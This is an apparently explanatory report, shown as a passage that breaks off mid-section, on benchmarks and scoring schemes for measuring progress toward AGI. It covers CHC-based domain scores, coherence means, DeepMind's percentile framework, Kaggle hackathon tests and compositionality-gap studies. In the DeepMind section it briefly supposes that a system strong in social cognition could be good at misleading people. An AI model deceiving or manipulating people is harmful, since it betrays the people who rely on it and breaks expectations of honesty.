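A model can use its working memory to make up for its lack of long-term storage. Developers put a whole codebase or weeks of correspondence into the context window, the text a model can consider at once, and the model answers as if it remembered all of it. But it has to process everything again each time, which takes a lot of computation, and too much material can overload its attention. *A Definition of AGI* predicts that the method will fail on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Henning points out in *Continual Learning* that information is lost when the window overflows, so a home robot, for example, can't remember which plants it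 watered last week.

The other contortion uses search in place of recall. A model that invents facts does better if a program first looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. "A Definition of AGI" argues that this hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no personal memory that grows as it works. Search can find the date of a treaty, but it can't find what a client said on Monday unless someone wrote it down.

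The team thinks a real solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as new experiences come in.

The boundary between an ability and a workaround is hard to draw exactly. People also write things down, and nobody thinks a lawyer less intelligent for keeping files. GPT-5 took the tests in its "Auto" mode, which can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and this could be seen as using good writing to get around weak reasoning. A Definition of AGI allows it but turns off web search for the memory tests. Its objections to the two contortions are practical, mainly that they are inefficient and fail on long tasks. If those are the reasons, an efficient and reliable system of notes ought to count as memory, and testers could measure whether a given system is efficient and reliable enough.

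### Models released since

No model released in 2026 seems to have a published score. The website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still uses the 2025 figures.

Several of GPT-5's zeros are probably out of date. One was for adaptation, which the team links to ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on those games suggest that a leading model would now have little trouble with a card-sorting test. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models already hallucinated at close to the human rate. Visual reasoning is less certain, because a model has to pass all five tests, which include reading clocks and charts. If a new model passed in all three areas and matched GPT-5's other scores, it would gain 7 points (1 + 4 + 2) and reach 64.

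Long-term storage matters more, but there is little evidence on it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* credits Astra with learning for itself, but only within one session. If that is right, Astra would still get zero, because every question in this domain comes in a later session. A product that saves notes about its user and rereads them might remember the Oxford comma and earn a point. The tester would have to decide whether the notes are part of the system or an external tool, and the team would probably be strict, given its view of retrieval.

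Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except this one, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a public model a 50 percent chance of scoring above 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later added a note to the same essay, reporting more confidence in the forecast after seeing newer models. The forecast depends largely on progress in memory, because no system can score above 95 without more than half of the storage points.

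### Turning ten scores into one

"A Definition of AGI" adds up the ten scores, which is the same as averaging them as percentages. Adding assumes that any strength can make up for any weakness. Ten more points in mathematics would raise the total as much as ten more in memory, even if the system already excelled at mathematics and remembered nothing.

The average is one member of a family called generalized means. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the generalized mean with exponent *p* is

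$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent *p* determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. With *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and when *p* is very negative, the result is close to the lowest score.

In percentages, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. They add up to 570, so

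$$M_1 = \frac{570}{10} = 57$$

For *p* = 0.5, one takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. The roots add up to 70.05, which gives

$$M_{0.5} = \left(\frac{70.05}{10}\right)^2 \approx 49$$

The formula is undefined at *p* = 0 because it contains 1/*p*, but its values approach the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. One of the ten scores is zero, so their product and the geometric mean are also zero. The mean is zero for every negative *p* too. GPT-4, with four zeros, also gets a geometric mean of zero, although it is plainly the weaker model.

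Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, proposes a compromise in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the ordinary average hides failures while the strict means wipe out real progress. The proposed measure therefore averages the generalized mean over all exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\text{coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

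GPT-5 gets about 24 percent and GPT-4 about 7 percent. These figures use the earlier total of 58. With the corrected score for working memory, GPT-5 gets about 23 percent.

A negative power of zero is undefined, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. This raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 15 percent. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, since every thousandfold increase doubles it. A billionth would give 8 percent and a thousandth 31 percent. The coherence score is much less sensitive to this choice. With a true zero, the half of the range below *p* = 0 adds nothing, and GPT-5 still gets about 22 percent.

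A more serious difficulty is that the coherence score changes sharply when a zero becomes a small number. Suppose GPT-5 earned a single point for long-term storage. Its ordinary total would rise from 57 to 58, but its coherence score would jump from 23 to 48 percent. Two testers who disagreed about that one point would report coherence scores that differ by about a factor of two. A measure this sensitive requires precise low scores, but scores based on pass marks are imprecise because they count a near miss as zero.

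The size of the penalty is also debatable. A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in the tenth would average 90 percent but have a coherence score of about 38. Such a large penalty seems defensible if the missing domain is memory, since a system that forgets everything overnight couldn't hold most jobs, but it is harder to justify if the missing domain is hearing.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 percent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, where the Pro version scored about 18 percent. GPT-4's 7 percent is also close to the 6 percent it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two such matches are weak evidence, especially as models now score over 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and nobody has shown that their coherence scores rose to match. The result also depends on where the stricter mean is applied. Each domain score is a sum of parts, and combining the parts of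 GPT-5's reasoning score with a weighted geometric mean instead lowers that score from 70 percent to 19 percent, because GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation.

*A Definition of AGI* had already conceded much of this. It compares the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up points. It also warns that the total could mislead, since a system could score 90 with no points for long-term storage and so have a kind of amnesia. It therefore recommends reporting the whole cognitive profile along with the total. For most purposes this seems better than any formula. Unlike a score of 57 or 24, the profile shows an employer at a glance that GPT-5 calculates well but stores nothing long-term.

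### Are the weights arbitrary?

The profile leaves some disputes open, because someone still has to decide which abilities to include and how much each one counts. *A Definition of AGI* gives 1 point each to planning, moving a mouse pointer quickly, and musical judgement, which includes telling which of two notes is higher. Speed as a whole counts as much as reasoning, though a model's speed depends partly on its hardware, so the same model could gain points by running on faster chips.

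"A Definition of AGI" weights its ten domains equally but acknowledges that other weights would be reasonable. The team chose equal weights because it doesn't know which abilities matter most in AI. In people, reasoning tests predict results on many other mental tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight, but this may not hold for machines. Equal weights also reward breadth, which is central to the definition.

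GPT-5's score depends on how the domains are weighted. It would be 60 instead of 57 if reasoning counted for 30 percent and the other domains shared the rest equally, and 44 if long-term storage were the domain given 30 percent. This makes "57 percent of the way to AGI" a rather imprecise statement. The weights have little effect on the claim that GPT-5 was an advance, because it did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain and no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

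Even if everyone accepted the weights, the total score would be only a rough measure of progress toward AGI, because some points are harder to gain than others. GPT-5 scored 6 points higher than GPT-4 in mathematics, but gaining the 10 points for long-term memory storage may require a new kind of model.

### Would 100 points be enough?

A system could pass every task and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI. Most of the tasks take minutes, and a person sets each of them. Running an office for a month requires memory, planning and an understanding of other people, which the battery tests, but it also requires noticing what needs doing without being asked. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes this distinction between what a system can think and what it can reliably do. It proposes measuring the second separately, using criteria including tool use,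 self-revision, cooperation with others and economic output.

Tests made for people may measure something different in a machine. Asking someone to repeat a list of words in order tests their short-term memory. A language model has the list in its prompt, so it can pass by copying. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory in text, but that is probably weak evidence of how well it would keep track of a long negotiation.

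*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) helps sort out these complaints by distinguishing between using a score to describe what happened on a test, to measure an underlying capability, and to predict results elsewhere. Each use needs its own evidence. Correct grading is enough for GPT-5's 57 points to describe how it did on the test. Treating them as a measure of its capabilities would require showing that the tasks draw on the same abilities in a model as in a person. Using them to predict how well it would do office work would require results from office work.

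The team can reply that it never meant to predict economic effects and that, unlike GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, it defines AGI by the abilities of one educated person. That reply addresses the complaint about jobs but not the one about copying.

A deaf adult, by contrast, would lose most of the points for auditory processing and couldn't reach 100, but nobody would doubt that adult's general intelligence. An AI system that only reads and writes might be in a similar position. A total of 100 is therefore too strict as a necessary standard. It makes most sense as a sufficient one, because it would be very hard to deny that a system with full marks matches people's main mental abilities.

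### Who does the grading?

The team expects graders to disagree, and says that people could publish their own estimates and readers can judge whether these are reasonable. Many tasks are easy to grade, such as reproducing a phone number. Others are matters of taste, including whether a synthetic voice sounds natural (2 points) and whether a conversation flows without long delays (1 point). The paper doesn't report how closely independent graders agree. Its own two totals for GPT-5 differ by a point because of an inconsistency in a table, and the coherence measure can magnify small errors like this.

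Outsiders also can't repeat all of the tests, because the induction score comes from the team's two private sets of Raven-style puzzles.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues for scrutinizing who writes a public standard for AGI, who certifies the results and who may revise the standard, because declaring that AGI has arrived could affect company valuations and trigger regulation. For the ten domains, the same group chose the tasks, set the pass marks and graded the models. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and the detailed task descriptions make the scheme easier to check than most definitions of AGI. An independent group could already run most of it, but so far nobody seems to have done so for a current model.

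### The theory behind the list

*A Definition of AGI* calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. It also refers readers to two critical articles published in *Applied Measurement in Education* in 2019: John Wasserman's "Deconstructing CHC" and Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom's "Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory", which covers empirical, clinical and policy questions. Psychologists evidently still disagree about the theory, so an AI test based on it is open to the same dispute.

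The list of broad abilities isn't fixed either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* compares the ten domains with a version of the list that has a single ability called long-term storage and retrieval. *A Definition of AGI* follows a later version that splits this ability in two, so long-term memory counts for 20 points instead of 10. If the two halves formed one domain, GPT-5 would score 20 percent in it, and its average across the nine domains would be 61 percent. That change of 4 points comes entirely from how psychologists draw the boundary between abilities.

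*A Definition of AGI* departs from the theory in some places. For example, it gives 3 points for producing images and short videos, while acknowledging that people usually need tools to do this, because turning abstract ideas into pictures has become an important part of general intelligence. That may be true, but it is a judgement about modern life rather than a finding about the structure of the human mind.

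The dispute over the theory matters a lot if the ten domains are supposed to be the real components of intelligence, because then psychologists need to have identified them correctly and AI abilities need to divide along the same lines. It matters less if the domains are a checklist, which only has to include things testers might forget. The theory has done that well in one respect. GPT-5 had looked close to human level on exams and office tasks, but the list, drawn from a century of mental testing, also included the simple ability to remember something until the next day.

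## Google DeepMind's ten faculties and its comparison with a human sample

*A Definition of AGI* set pass marks for its tasks but did not test people on them. In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and twelve colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed comparing AI systems with a large sample of adults on every capability tested. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. The team includes Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal intelligence formula, and Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the work on levels of AGI. The team argues that earlier tests cover too little of human cognition and lack a robust comparison with people.

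### The ten faculties

The first eight faculties are basic building blocks. The last two are composite, because they need several of the others at once.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions, such as mouse movements |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters while still noticing unexpected changes |
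| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Keeping track of facts, events, skills and intentions over time |
| Reasoning | Deduction, induction, analogy, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks |
| Problem solving (composite) | Solving problems in particular domains, from everyday physics to science |
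| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, understanding other minds, cooperating, negotiating |

The faculties are divided into smaller parts. Metacognition, for example, has three. The first is knowledge of one's own abilities, memory, ways of learning and habits. The second, monitoring, includes judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors and remembering where a piece of information came from. The third, control, uses both to correct errors or choose a better way to learn.

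In the office, a system with good metacognition would know that it often misreads handwriting. It would estimate a 70 percent chance that it had read an invoice correctly, notice that the total doesn't match the items, and reread it before paying.

DeepMind's list differs from the one in *A Definition of AGI* partly because the two draw on different evidence. *A Definition of AGI* uses CHC theory, which rests on differences between people's test scores. The DeepMind team drew on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. These methods can also reveal abilities that nearly all adults share, such as ignoring a conversation at the next desk.

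DeepMind's list treats attention, metacognition and executive functions as separate faculties, but none of them is a domain in *A Definition of AGI*. That scheme gives planning, adapting to a changed rule and avoiding confident false answers only 6 points out of 100 between them. It has separate domains for general knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, which the DeepMind list spreads over memory, reasoning, perception and generation. Working memory is also a separate domain in that scheme, but DeepMind classes it as an executive function. DeepMind doesn't count speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, though the team wants testers to measure it throughout.

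Some of the faculties still overlap. The team notes that researchers often count attention control as an executive function, so an easily distracted system could lose marks under both attention and executive functions. The team calls the list a starting point and expects AI systems to develop capabilities that don't fit it. AI systems can already do some things that people can't, such as producing pictures directly.

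The team scores what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. A system that stores memories in files gets the same credit as one that stores them by adjusting its weights, if both remember equally well. *A Definition of AGI* treats workarounds like storing memories in files with more skepticism.

### From task scores to percentiles

In the proposed test, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to people, and then plot where the system falls among the human scores.

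Testers should keep the tasks private and have an outside party audit them. They should also include tasks that isolate a single faculty, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. The tasks should range from easy to very hard for people. They should also vary in format, because a question's layout can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

The human sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high school degree. The team wants a wide range of people, but wants them to have the knowledge that real-world situations require, which most people acquire through schooling and adult life. Participants should get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system.

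The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms:

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \frac{\text{people who score below the system}}{\text{people in the sample}}$$

Suppose a system beats 430 of 1,000 people on the attention tasks, which puts it at the 43rd percentile. The testers then add 250 adults who left school earlier, and the system beats 200 of them. It has now beaten 630 of 1,250 people, or 50.4 percent, so it is just above the median even though its answers haven't changed. The effect would probably be larger for mathematics, where schooling matters more.

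Testers also have to combine the results of the tasks within a faculty into one score. They could average them, but the team suggests that item response theory might work better. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each task together with the ability of each person or system.

Whichever method they choose, testers should report how uncertain their results are. The team names three main sources of uncertainty: poor or repetitive tasks, tasks that don't isolate the faculty being tested, and the randomness of AI systems, which can give very different answers to the same question.

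The size of the human sample matters too, especially near the top of the scale. Suppose a system outperforms 97 percent of the population. In a random sample of 100 people, there is a 19 percent chance that at most one person would beat it, and the system would then be placed at the 99th percentile or higher. With a sample of 1,000, it would almost never be placed that high.

### What a high profile would show

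*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* describes three possible profiles. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample on every faculty.

The description of the first profile seems too harsh, because it would apply to most people. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times). But scores on different mental tests are correlated, as Spearman found. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Each score then behaves like a random number of its own minus a random number that all ten scores share. A person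 is above the median on everything only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, and the chance of that is 1 in 11.

Even if scores across the ten faculties were fairly strongly correlated, ten people out of eleven would fall below the median on at least one faculty. A system at the 45th percentile for attention and the 80th for everything else would be more capable than most of the sample. A lower threshold, such as the fifth percentile, would better distinguish a real gap from the ordinary unevenness found in people.

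Scoring at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but the team would still want further scrutiny, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a surgeon, so a system could know more about surgery than 99 percent of the sample but less than any surgeon. GDPval, which compares models with practitioners in each occupation, would be much more likely to reveal this gap.

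A profile also shows only what a system can do, which the team distinguishes from the system's propensities, such as how willing it is to take risks. The difference is especially important for social cognition, which includes deception and persuasion, abilities the team acknowledges could be harmful. A high score there may mean that a system is good at misleading people, but the profile wouldn't show whether it tends to do so.

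The three profiles in the paper's charts are hypothetical. Both the systems and the human scores are invented to illustrate the method.

### Testing the model or the whole system

A company might sell a model together with a search engine, a file store and hidden instructions. The DeepMind team recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to the product's performance. The team adds that the human brain, too, has distinct but connected systems.

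The drawback is that the same model counts as more or less intelligent depending on its harness, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. The team compares this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. It also gives the example of a test of memory for historical events, which measures how well a system searches rather than what it remembers if the system can search the web.

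The team has no general solution and leaves the decision to the designers of each test. At a minimum, it wants the people in the human sample to have the same tools as the AI. That would make the history test fair, but the test would then compare how well people and machines search rather than how well they remember.

The recommendation to test whole systems therefore conflicts with the requirement that tasks isolate a faculty. Which one to follow should probably depend on what the tester wants to know. An employer who wants a briefing on the Congress of Vienna should test the system with its search engine, while a researcher who wants to know why the briefing is wrong should also test the system without it.

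Testers can measure a component's contribution directly if they can switch it off. *Gubernaut* (2026) does this for a software layer that regulates the emotional state of a language-model agent, comparing results with the layer on and off while keeping the underlying model, the conversation and the source of stress the same. The paper claims measured effects on two of DeepMind's ten faculties and behavioural evidence for a third. The experiment tests one component's contribution and doesn't compare a whole system with people.

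### From a faculty to a job

Researchers also haven't shown how faculty scores relate to performance at work. The DeepMind team thinks a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding would probably handle complex social interactions badly. It acknowledges that researchers still need to demonstrate these links and find out how much each faculty matters.

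The workplace study by Prunty and colleagues relied on employees' ratings of how important each capability was. A stronger study would give many AI systems both the faculty tests and a set of real jobs, then check whether the test scores predict job performance. If attention scores didn't predict performance at office work, that would mean either that attention matters less than expected or that the tests don't measure it.

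Until someone does such a study, a profile is more useful for diagnosis than for prediction. The team similarly calls tests on real workflows "absolutely critical" before deployment, citing GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as examples. If a system fails at part of the work, faculty tests could help explain why.

### The Kaggle hackathon

Most of the tests the framework needs don't exist yet. The team thinks there are many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and knowledge, but found the largest gaps in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. DeepMind therefore invited the public to design tests for these five on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. The launch post, also titled *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offered $200,000 in prizes. The two best entries for each faculty would get $10,000 each, and the four best overall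 $25,000 each.

The nocode.tech opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* says that entries closed on 16 April and the results came out on 1 June as planned. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that one of the grand prize winners was obviously AI-generated, but it doesn't name the entry or examine the test. Even if the complaint is true, the test could still be good, and the way to find out would be an independent audit of the kind the framework requires.

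One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition by two researchers at the company Eros. Many tests of metacognition rely only on a model's stated confidence in its answers. A tester can group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. If a model gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

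However, a model may report its confidence accurately and then ignore it. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, suggests using bets to find out what confidence a model acts on. Suppose a right answer wins *W* dollars, a wrong one loses *L*, and declining to answer costs nothing. A model that believes it has a probability *p* of being right can expect to gain

$$pW - (1-p)L$$

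from answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*W* + *L*). With a gain of $10 and a loss of $30, the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent sure. If it says that it is 60 percent sure and answers anyway, its behaviour doesn't match its stated confidence. The calculation assumes that the model is rational, wants to maximise its winnings and doesn't mind risk.

GAUGE tests for the same kind of mismatch over several turns of conversation. According to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), it measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether the model behaves differently when unsure, for example by declining to answer, and whether the two are connected. The researchers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual questions, but the announcement doesn't give their scores.

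Turn Bench, by zxsimon and a partner, won a prize for executive functions. It consists of simple turn-based games whose conditions change partway through. In the Farm Games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Then the goal changes, and the player may have to abandon the farm. In one game, Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, then that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building.

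The Battle Games resemble a simplified Pokémon fight in which the player has to discover which creatures are strong against which. Qwen3-30B found its best match on the third turn but spent the next ten or so retesting the others. By then the strengths had reversed, and it didn't look for a better match. zxsimon attributes this to poor working memory and a lack of flexibility. The two are hard to separate in a single game, which illustrates how hard it is to build a task that isolates one ability.

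To save compute, the software ends a game once the model can no longer win. In the Farm Games, it also awards a win as soon as the model makes the right change of strategy. This works because models that made the change nearly always went on to win, and it focuses the test on that decision.

Five people tried the Battle Games and found them trivial. That suggests the models' failures are real gaps, but five volunteers aren't a representative sample of adults. Anyone can play the games online, so the test isn't held out. zxsimon doubts that the scores predict performance on real work, and points out that a model's results can depend on how the tester words the prompt.

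raman369ai (2026), in *Prajna-Bench*, gives a table of scores for another metacognition entry, though it isn't clear whether this one won anything. It tested seven models on 100 items each, in three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.53, and Google's small open model Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. The differences between the models were larger than chance would explain (p = 0.002). The scores date from April, so newer models may do better. To turn 0.58 into a percentile, a tester would have to give the same items to a human sample.

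No profile of a real AI system on all ten faculties seems to have appeared by early December 2026. DeepMind launched its next public test on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November. The exam measures how reliably models answer easy questions and doesn't produce such a profile. It came with a second hackathon, which offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

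## Testing capabilities in combination: Skill-Mix and its successors

A cognitive profile scores each capability separately, but most work needs several at once. DeepMind's list includes two composite faculties for this reason, but ten capabilities can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples.

Suppose that each capability works 95 percent of the time and that failures are independent. A task that needs all ten then succeeds with probability

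$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

For the whole task to succeed 95 percent of the time, each capability would have to work 99.5 percent of the time.

Real failures may not be independent. If all ten capabilities fail on the same occasions, the task succeeds 95 percent of the time. If no two fail together, the ten failure rates of 5 percent add up and the task succeeds 50 percent of the time. Separate scores of 95 percent are therefore compatible with any joint result between 50 and 95 percent. A result below 50 percent would mean that some capabilities work worse together than alone.

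This could happen in several ways. Suppose an angry client sends the office system a long complaint and asks to move a meeting. The complaint takes up context that the system also needs for the calendar. If the system compensates for a poor memory by rereading its notes, it has less room for them. The brisk style that suits checking dates may spoil the apology. The system also has to work out that it should check the calendar before promising a time, whereas a memory test makes the need for memory obvious.

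*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found a simple case of interference, in which models got worse at a task combining several simple tasks when the prompt contained more worked examples of those simple tasks. The average accuracy of Llama-13B, a small, old model, dropped by 7.5 percent as the number of examples per simple task rose from 2 to 30.

### How Skill-Mix works

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested randomly drawn combinations of skills. They collected 101 language skills from textbooks on logic, rhetoric and related subjects, including metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P then Q"). Each skill appears on Wikipedia, so any large language model has probably read about it. The researchers also chose 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as gardening and duelling.

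For each test, a program draws *k* skills and one topic. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and has to write a text on the topic that illustrates all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. It may then revise its answer. The sentence limit forces the model to combine at least two skills in one sentence, rather than write a separate, unrelated sentence for each skill.

In one example, the topic was sewing and the skills were modus ponens, red herring and metaphor. The model's text compared stitches to notes in a symphony, then added an unrelated question about whether the reader had noticed that the early bird sounds like Mozart. It got credit for the metaphor and the red herring but not for modus ponens.

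A text can earn *k* + 3 points, one for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. GPT-4 graded every text three times, and a majority vote decided each point. Most models wrote three texts for each of 100 combinations, and only the best of the three counted. The table gives the percentage of combinations that earned full marks. In the harsher version, Yu and colleagues left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name.

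| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

Taking the best of three texts raises the models' scores. GPT-4's score of 29 percent for six skills means that a single attempt succeeded between 10 and 29 percent of the time, depending on how often the successes fell on the same combinations.

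Multiplying probabilities would explain much of the decline. By one of the paper's measures, GPT-4 showed an average of 84 percent of the skills when it had to combine six. If each skill appeared independently 84 percent of the time, all six would appear together 35 percent of the time, not far above the actual 29 percent. But the average was 96 percent when GPT-4 had to combine only two skills, so each skill also became somewhat harder to show in a larger group. The skills may interfere with one another, or six may simply be hard to fit into five sentences.

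Grading is a weak point, since GPT-4 graded its own texts. Yu and colleagues tried LLaMA-2 as a second grader, but it gave higher grades overall, especially to models from its own family. Human graders were not clearly better, since five researchers who graded a small sample differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's grades.

### Could the model have read it somewhere?

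The random draw makes it unlikely that a model has seen a given combination before. The 84 skills in the harsher version form about 406 million sets of six, and pairing each set with each of 100 topics gives about 41 billion combinations. For a model to have seen them all, its training text would need at least one suitable passage for each.

Yu and colleagues estimated how many such passages there are. Let *p* be the average share of sentences that show a given skill, *q* the share that concern a given topic, and *L* the number of sentences in the training text. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of sentences that contain a particular combination is

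$$p^k \, q \, L$$

The Skill-Mix paper uses RedPajama, an open collection of training text, to put *p* at no more than 1.44 percent, *q* at no more than 0.22 percent and *L* at no more than 50 billion. The expected number of times a given combination appears is then at most 0.07 for five skills and 0.001 for six, so no more than about 7 percent of the five-skill combinations and 0.1 percent of the six-skill ones should appear in the text.

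GPT-4 got full marks on 12 and 8 percent of them in the harsher version. Even if it had copied every combination that appeared in its training data, at least 5 of the 12 percentage points, and nearly all of the 8, would come from new combinations. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was doing more than repeating its training data.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that skills occur independently, which Skill-Mix checked only for pairs. A writer who uses one rhetorical device may well use four more. If real text contained five-skill combinations just twice as often as estimated, copying could account for all of GPT-4's successes with five skills. The estimate would have to be much further off to explain the six-skill result this way. The calculation also uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, and the scores come from at most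 100 combinations.

A new combination of skills is also a limited kind of novelty. A model that has seen many pairs of skills might combine familiar pieces to write a text that uses five. People do much the same, so this doesn't count against the model, but it means that success in writing five sentences about sewing is little evidence of how well the model would do on long tasks.

### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

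Skill-Mix does not test each skill separately, so a model might fail only because it does not understand one of the skills, such as modus ponens. Multi-step questions allow a cleaner comparison because a tester can also ask about each step on its own.

Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall separately, a failure that became known as the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose individual steps it gets right. In one of the paper's tasks, the model is given the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and has to produce the birth year of its author, John Boyne (1971).

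They found that the gap shrinks with model size but doesn't disappear. In the Llama 3 family, it fell from 72 percent for the smallest model to 39 percent for the largest. Reasoning before answering helped more. GPT-4o had a gap of 49 percent, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of about the same age, had a gap of 18 percent. DeepSeek's reasoning model reduced the gap less, from 41 to 31 percent.

Newer models still often fail longer questions even when they can do each step separately. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step multiple-choice questions for *Omanic*. In one, the model has to identify the author of *Candida* (Shaw) and his country (Ireland), calculate how many three-person committees a group of seven can form (35), and name the Irish party founded that many years before 1968 (Fine Gael). When models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all four steps right separately,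 they still answered only about 60 percent of the full questions correctly without written reasoning. Writing out the steps added about 22 percentage points.

Part of the gap may only reflect unreliable knowledge, because a model can answer a question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Skill-Mix, therefore counted a fact as known only if the model gave the same correct answer to several rewordings, and also required the model to answer each step correctly when asked separately. Three small open models with almost equally reliable knowledge then failed 0, 12 and 47 percent of the two-step questions. With only 17 to 25 questions per model, the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of 47 points is too large to be due to luck alone, and unreliable knowledge can't explain it. Having the models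 write out their reasoning cut the failures by a factor of three to five.

Models seem to do even worse when a task mixes different kinds of reasoning. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a commonsense step with an arithmetic step. For example, a garage contains one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all electrical items go into a weatherproof cabinet. The model has to say how many items go into the cabinet (five). Across 61 models, median accuracy was above 85 percent on each step alone but only 42 percent on the combined question, even though the models wrote out their reasoning.

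Failures on the separate steps can't account for this. Qwen3 14B got 93.3 percent of the common-sense steps and 94.4 percent of the arithmetic steps right. Even if the two kinds of error never coincided, it would get both steps right 87.7 percent of the time, but it answered only 60.6 percent of the combined questions correctly. People without special expertise had no such gap, getting both parts right in 78.9 percent of cases and the whole question right in 82.8 percent.

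Alazraki and colleagues found little or no gap on two older tests in which both steps require the same kind of reasoning. They think questions that mix kinds of reasoning are rare in training data, and that models answering them mainly activate the neurons they use for mathematics.

### Longer chains and changes of skill

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skill²-Bench, the newest successor to Skill-Mix. The researcher Sanjeev Arora worked on both benchmarks. Skill²-Bench is built from 558 skills in nine domains, including coding, planning and creative writing. Each task is a single scenario with two to ten steps. Neighbouring steps come from different domains, and each step depends on the answer to the one before.

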